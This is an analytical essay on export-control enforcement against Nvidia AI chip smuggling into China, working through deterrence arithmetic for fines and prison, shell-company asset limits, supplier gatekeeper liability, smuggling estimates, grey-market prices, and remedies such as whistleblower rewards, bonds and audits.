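Heavier fines would probably make large suppliers more careful, but they would do little to stop the shell companies that move chips into China. A large supplier has assets to lose and earns an ordinary profit on each sale, while a shell company may own almost nothing and by late 2026 could reportedly sell a server in China for several times its price elsewhere. For both, the chance of being punished matters as much as the size of the penalty.

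### What a fine has to outweigh

In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a gamble. Someone who cares only about money will break the law if the gain is greater than the punishment multiplied by the chance of being punished. A government can therefore deter people by catching more offenders or by punishing them more heavily.

In the invented chain, the server maker sells $100 million of servers, so the maximum civil fine is $200 million. If it earns 10% on the sale, it gains $10 million:

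$10 million ÷ $200 million = 5%

The fine deters this seller only if the chance of having to pay it is above 5%. For a seller that earns 30%, the chance must be above 15%.

These figures assume that the seller knows the odds, is indifferent to risk, keeps its profit if caught and pays the maximum fine immediately. BIS is often more lenient. If it treats the sale as an ordinary violation and fines the seller the value of the transaction, the two thresholds double to 10% and 30%.

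Losing export rights would have the opposite effect. Suppose a denial order would cost the server maker $2 billion in future profits. The total punishment would then be $2.2 billion, and a chance of about one in 220 of being punished would be enough to outweigh a $10 million gain. But the seller has to believe that the government would issue the order, and the US government's retreat over ZTE gives a large company some reason for doubt.

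Prison is harder to put a price on. To be deterred by a 5% chance of prison, an owner who stands to make $10 million would have to dread it as much as losing $200 million. Many people probably do, since they can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found that the certainty of being caught deters crime much better than long sentences do. Most of that research concerns street crime, but it suggests that raising the 20-year maximum would add little deterrence.

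### A company with nothing to lose

Now suppose the seller is a shell company with assets of $1 million, whose owner takes the profits out as soon as they arrive. Even if BIS is certain to catch it, the company loses $1 million and its owner gains $10 million. Raising the fine from $200 million to $2 billion adds no deterrence, because the company can still pay only $1 million.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) argues that a company that cannot pay for all the harm it may cause treats any loss larger than its assets as if it were equal to them, so it takes too little care and engages in too much dangerous activity. Hao Global may be an example. The US attorney in Houston said it had "virtually no assets or resources" (Dennis, 2026, *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China*), so prison was the only serious threat to its owner.

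### A $200 account

Penalties based on transaction value work even less well for model access. If a reseller sells a $200 API account to a customer barred by US sanctions, a fine of twice the value is $400, too little to justify a week of an investigator's time.

The fine is also too small to make precautions worthwhile for the reseller. If one customer in 100 is barred and a proper ownership check costs $50, the reseller spends $5,000 on checks for each barred customer it finds. If it skips the checks, it pays at most $400 in fines per barred customer, even if the government catches every violation. The customer could use the account to distil a model, and what it gains from that is unrelated to the $200 it paid.

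US law partly addresses this with a fixed maximum fine of about $378,000 per sanctions violation. At that level, the checks are worthwhile if the chance of punishment exceeds about 1.3%. However, authorities rarely impose the maximum for small sales, and Amazon paid only a tiny fraction of it.

### Suppliers as gatekeepers

When penalties don't deter wrongdoers, the law can put pressure on people whose help they need. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman called these people gatekeepers in a 1986 article. He argued that making them liable is sensible when direct penalties fail and three other conditions hold: the gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent the wrong, they can detect it at a reasonable cost, and the wrongdoer can't simply find a more cooperative gatekeeper.

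Nvidia meets the last condition fairly well because few companies make comparable chips, but a small reseller does not, because a smuggler it turns away can try another. Second-hand sales also weaken Nvidia's control over who gets its chips, since a buyer can get them from a failing data centre without going through Nvidia.

A gatekeeper that pays for every mistake will also refuse lawful customers. Suppose the server maker is strictly liable whenever its buyer diverts the servers, however carefully it checked, and the authorities discover and punish a quarter of diversions. Selling to a smuggler then costs it $50 million on average. Since it earns $10 million on any sale, it should refuse every buyer that seems more than 20% likely to be a smuggler:

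$10 million ÷ $50 million = 20%

Four out of five buyers just above that line are honest. If the server maker also fears the $2 billion denial order, it should refuse buyers who are 98% likely to be honest. A defence for suppliers that made reasonable checks would reduce this problem, but it would also protect a supplier that a skilled forger had deceived.

### How many chips reach China?

The most detailed public estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate doesn't include chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

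Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. It added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, discounted the doubtful ones and scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a middle estimate of about 530,000. It also multiplied the estimated number of grey-market sellers in China by their typical sales, which gave a middle estimate of about 700,000.

The first method depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of allegations. No court has confirmed the quantity in either case. The Megaspeed figure comes from comparing at least 136,000 processors that the company reportedly imported with about 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. If both numbers are right, they are hard to reconcile with Huang's assurance that Nvidia had counted every chip.

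Estimates of the share of smuggling that is discovered are largely guesswork. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered rates as low as 10%. The 25% includes discoveries by journalists as well as officials, and many discoveries never lead to a penalty, so the fact that it exceeds the 5% threshold doesn't show that fines already work.

Earlier estimates are lower but compatible. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggested that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated the equivalent of 452,000 H100s through 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

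Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might differences in how the two countries classify goods or determine their origin. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million.

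Smuggling is evidently large, but none of these estimates is precise enough to show whether a new penalty has reduced it.

### The smuggler's reward

Prices indicate scarcity more quickly. Those below are all for a server with eight B300 chips. Reuters reported the first two, in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The Financial Times reported the June and October prices, according to Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* and TechRadar. The South China Morning Post reported the last, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026).

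| Date | Price in China | Price elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About $570,000 | About $500,000 |
| April 2026 | About $1 million | About $550,000 |
| June 2026 | About $1.1 million | About $400,000 |
| October 2026 | About $2.8 million | About $600,000 |
| Early December 2026 | About $3 million | $770,000 to $1.2 million |

The prices elsewhere vary partly because the servers differ. In *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, Ferreira (2026) found that some Chinese sellers asked even more, up to $3.4 million. But people in the trade warned that many sellers may be middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*.

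Reuters' sources linked the April shortage to the Supermicro prosecution the month before, which suggests that enforcement made smuggling harder. But demand was also growing quickly, and a dispute over the terms for selling H200 chips to China had held up a legal alternative.

Scarcity also makes each successful shipment more profitable. In late 2025, a smuggler who bought a server for $500,000 and sold it for $570,000 made $70,000 before expenses. A fine of twice the purchase price, or $1 million, would have been enough to deter him if the chance of paying it was above 7%. In December 2026, a smuggler who bought a server for $1 million and sold it for $3 million made $2 million. Twice the purchase price is now also $2 million, so the fine cancels out his gain only if he is certain to pay it. If BIS could fine him twice the Chinese sale price instead, a chance above about 33% would be enough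 to deter him.

A server maker sells at the ordinary price and gets none of this extra money. That strengthens the case for making suppliers liable, because a fine large enough to deter them may be far too small to deter the smuggler.

### How likely is punishment?

BIS enforces controls on many goods besides AI chips. In 2025 CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget at the time. By July 2026 that budget was $122 million, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler asked Congress for $301 million. He said investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*.

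Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* reports that the administration asked for $450 million for the whole of BIS in the 2027 financial year, compared with $235 million the year before. The Senate's bill would provide $414.2 million, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans. The administration's request would raise the number of BIS officers stationed abroad from 25 to more than 65. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick's claim that each enforcement agent brings in three to ten times what he or she costs.

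The agency completed 1,840 checks on buyers in the 2025 financial year, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Those checks covered all kinds of controlled products in 73 countries, an average of about 25 checks per country.

BIS advertises an 18-fold rise in penalties, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but a few large cases can produce such a jump. Its 53 administrative cases in the 2025 financial year brought in about $108 million. If that includes the full $95 million that Cadence owed BIS, the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000 each.

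Punishment can also take years. Cadence's violations took place between 2015 and 2020, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), and the company settled in July 2025. If a seller values money in a year's time 10% less than money today, a $200 million fine five years away feels like a fine of about $118 million today. The threshold for the seller earning 10% then rises from 5% to 8%. Charges in smuggling cases have come faster, one to three years after most of the alleged shipments.

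BIS wants Congress to extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten. That would let the agency punish more old violations, but it wouldn't bring penalties any sooner.

### What changed after the crackdown?

Smugglers and their customers have adapted to enforcement. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained models on Nvidia chips there and planned to take the finished models home (Fortune (2025)). They did not need to smuggle the chips. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits to export US-made AI chips or send them through the country, as Free Malaysia Today's *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (2025) reports.

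The permits evidently did not stop smuggling through Malaysia. In June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers worth $13 million that had been declared as computer components, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The seizure does show that local officers had begun to catch some shipments themselves.

The November 2026 rule on renting may have pushed some demand back towards smuggling. Freedom Bunker reports that B300 rents inside China rose by nearly 10% after mid-November. Meanwhile, data centres in Southeast Asia began selling equipment they could no longer rent to Chinese customers. Those second-hand servers could be a new source for smugglers, and Nvidia may not know who the buyers are.

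Suppliers' behaviour changed more clearly. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. In 2026 Nvidia cut the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half. It also reportedly asked manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

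On 30 November, Nvidia created the post of chief compliance officer alongside its new tracking requirement for foreign cloud providers. It has not said what happens to a provider that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

It's hard to know how much of this was due to fear of liability. No government had fined Nvidia over smuggled chips, and the maximum penalties had hardly changed. But prosecutors had charged a co-founder of one of its partners, and BIS had issued a new rule. Huang had also resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, returned within 11 days, and was due to face House committees the day after the announcement (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*). In the days after he resigned, Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market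 value, according to Lau and colleagues, which is far more than any export fine.

### Raising the chance of detection

CNAS proposed paying people who report export control violations, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for securities fraud. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalty and had paid them more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. A bipartisan Senate bill of April 2025 would create a similar programme for export controls.

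In the invented chain, a clerk who reported the $100 million sale could receive between $20 million and $60 million. A seller that earned $10 million couldn't afford to pay the clerk enough to stay quiet. But a share of the penalty is worth nothing if the company has no money, so the programme would need a fund to reward reports about shell companies. CNAS also suggested letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as they already can when a contractor defrauds the government.

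Audits are more useful when the person being audited can't prepare for them, as the brokers in the Supermicro case allegedly did with dummy servers. An inspector could choose chips at random and have each one sign a message. If a data centre has lost 200 of its 1,000 chips, a sample of 20 is almost certain to include a missing one:

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

The inspector would still have to be sure the chips were responding from the right building. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for enforceable checks by distributors and resellers, and for chip makers to verify that their products reach only authorised buyers.

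Lenders have their own reason to investigate, since a bank that lends $80 million against servers loses its collateral if they vanish. The bank also sees the borrower's payments. Congress could require lenders to verify the chips' location every few months and make them liable if they fail to. This would miss smugglers who don't borrow, such as Hsu, whose money came largely by wire from China.

Insurers could do a similar job, as some already do for Russian oil. Since December 2022, Western insurers have been allowed to cover most tankers carrying Russian oil to other countries only if the oil was sold below a price cap. Russia responded partly by using old tankers with non-Western insurers. A data centre operator that wanted to avoid questions could likewise look for an insurer outside the United States, although it would still need American chips.

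### Making sure someone can pay

The simplest way to deal with a company that has few assets is to make it put up money in advance. US customs already requires importers to post a bond, which is a guarantee from an insurer or similar firm that the government will receive what the importer owes. BIS could require a bond from any advanced-chip distributor without substantial assets.

If the distributor stands to gain $10 million and has a one in four chance of being caught, the bond must be above $40 million. Assuming a premium of 1% a year, an honest distributor would pay about $400,000 annually. The guarantor would also want to know who was getting the servers, because it would have to pay if they disappeared.

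At December 2026 prices, however, a smuggler who diverted 100 servers bought for a total of $100 million could make a $200 million profit, and the bond would have to be $800 million to deter him. Few honest distributors could get a guarantee that large. Bonds could therefore deter distributors that might otherwise be careless or tempted by an ordinary profit, but they are unlikely to deter a smuggler who expects to triple his money.

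Compulsory insurance is better suited to accidents than to deliberate crimes, which insurers generally refuse to cover and some states forbid them to cover. If a cloud provider or model developer were careless, insurance would ensure that victims were paid, and Weil's proposal relies on such insurance. Shavell warned, however, that insurance can make people less careful if the insurer can't observe their precautions and adjust the premium.

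Congress could also make parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' violations. In United States v. Bestfoods (1998), the Supreme Court confirmed that owning and controlling a subsidiary doesn't normally make a parent liable for what the subsidiary does. But EU competition law presumes that a parent directed a subsidiary it wholly owns, so the fine can reflect the whole group's size. A similar rule for export controls would stop a large company from avoiding liability by setting up a small reseller. It wouldn't have helped with Hao Global, because that company belonged to one man.

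### The industry's objections

Nvidia argues that restrictions on selling to China let Huawei take the market. It also says US policy has long encouraged cloud companies everywhere to build on American technology. If every sale exposed suppliers to huge fines, they would presumably sell less abroad, and some foreign customers would choose Chinese chips.

For now, though, those customers would struggle to find enough Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. The objection is stronger for buyers with modest needs, whom Huawei could supply.

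Caution is already affecting lawful customers. Halting all server shipments to Malaysia would go further than the November rule, which still allows some sales there. A Singapore cloud provider said that Nvidia's 51% condition would "definitely hurt business" if strictly applied, according to TechRadar.

Some suppliers also break the law because they don't understand it, and a bigger fine can't deter someone who doesn't know there is a rule. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, reports that Coastal PVA had no formal export compliance procedures and didn't know it needed a licence. Exyte's Chinese subsidiary didn't realise that the rules covered deliveries within China. BIS's budget request would fund hundreds of new enforcement staff, but *More Guards, No Guides* argues that it offers nothing to improve guidance or clear the licensing backlog.

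That argument is less convincing for the largest companies, which can afford lawyers. Applied Materials feared that waiting for a licence could put $1 billion a year in business at risk. It then wrongly concluded that finishing its machines in South Korea took them outside US control. Its $252 million fine was about a quarter of the yearly sales it feared losing. BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, has complained that companies too often treat penalties as "a mere cost of doing business".

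### Where US liability runs out

Courts in most countries refuse to enforce another country's fines. If a distributor in Kuala Lumpur has no assets in the United States, BIS can't collect from it through an ordinary Malaysian lawsuit. BIS can still cut the distributor off from US goods or persuade Malaysia to act under its own law. A cutoff is a serious threat to a company that wants to keep buying chips, but not to one whose owner plans to abandon it after a single deal.

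Reselling the chips inside China isn't illegal under Chinese law, so sellers can advertise them on social media. Chinese law may even punish people for helping to enforce US controls. In January 2021, China's Commerce Ministry issued rules that let it forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign measures against them.

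Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, told Kharon in 2026 that until recently an exporter could require a Chinese distributor to disclose its customers' full names. That became harder after Beijing told Chinese businesses to ignore US sanctions on several oil refineries. He expects some distributors to keep cooperating because they value their American and European suppliers. Others may decide that naming a customer is the greater risk, and a US supplier that insists on names may lose the sale.
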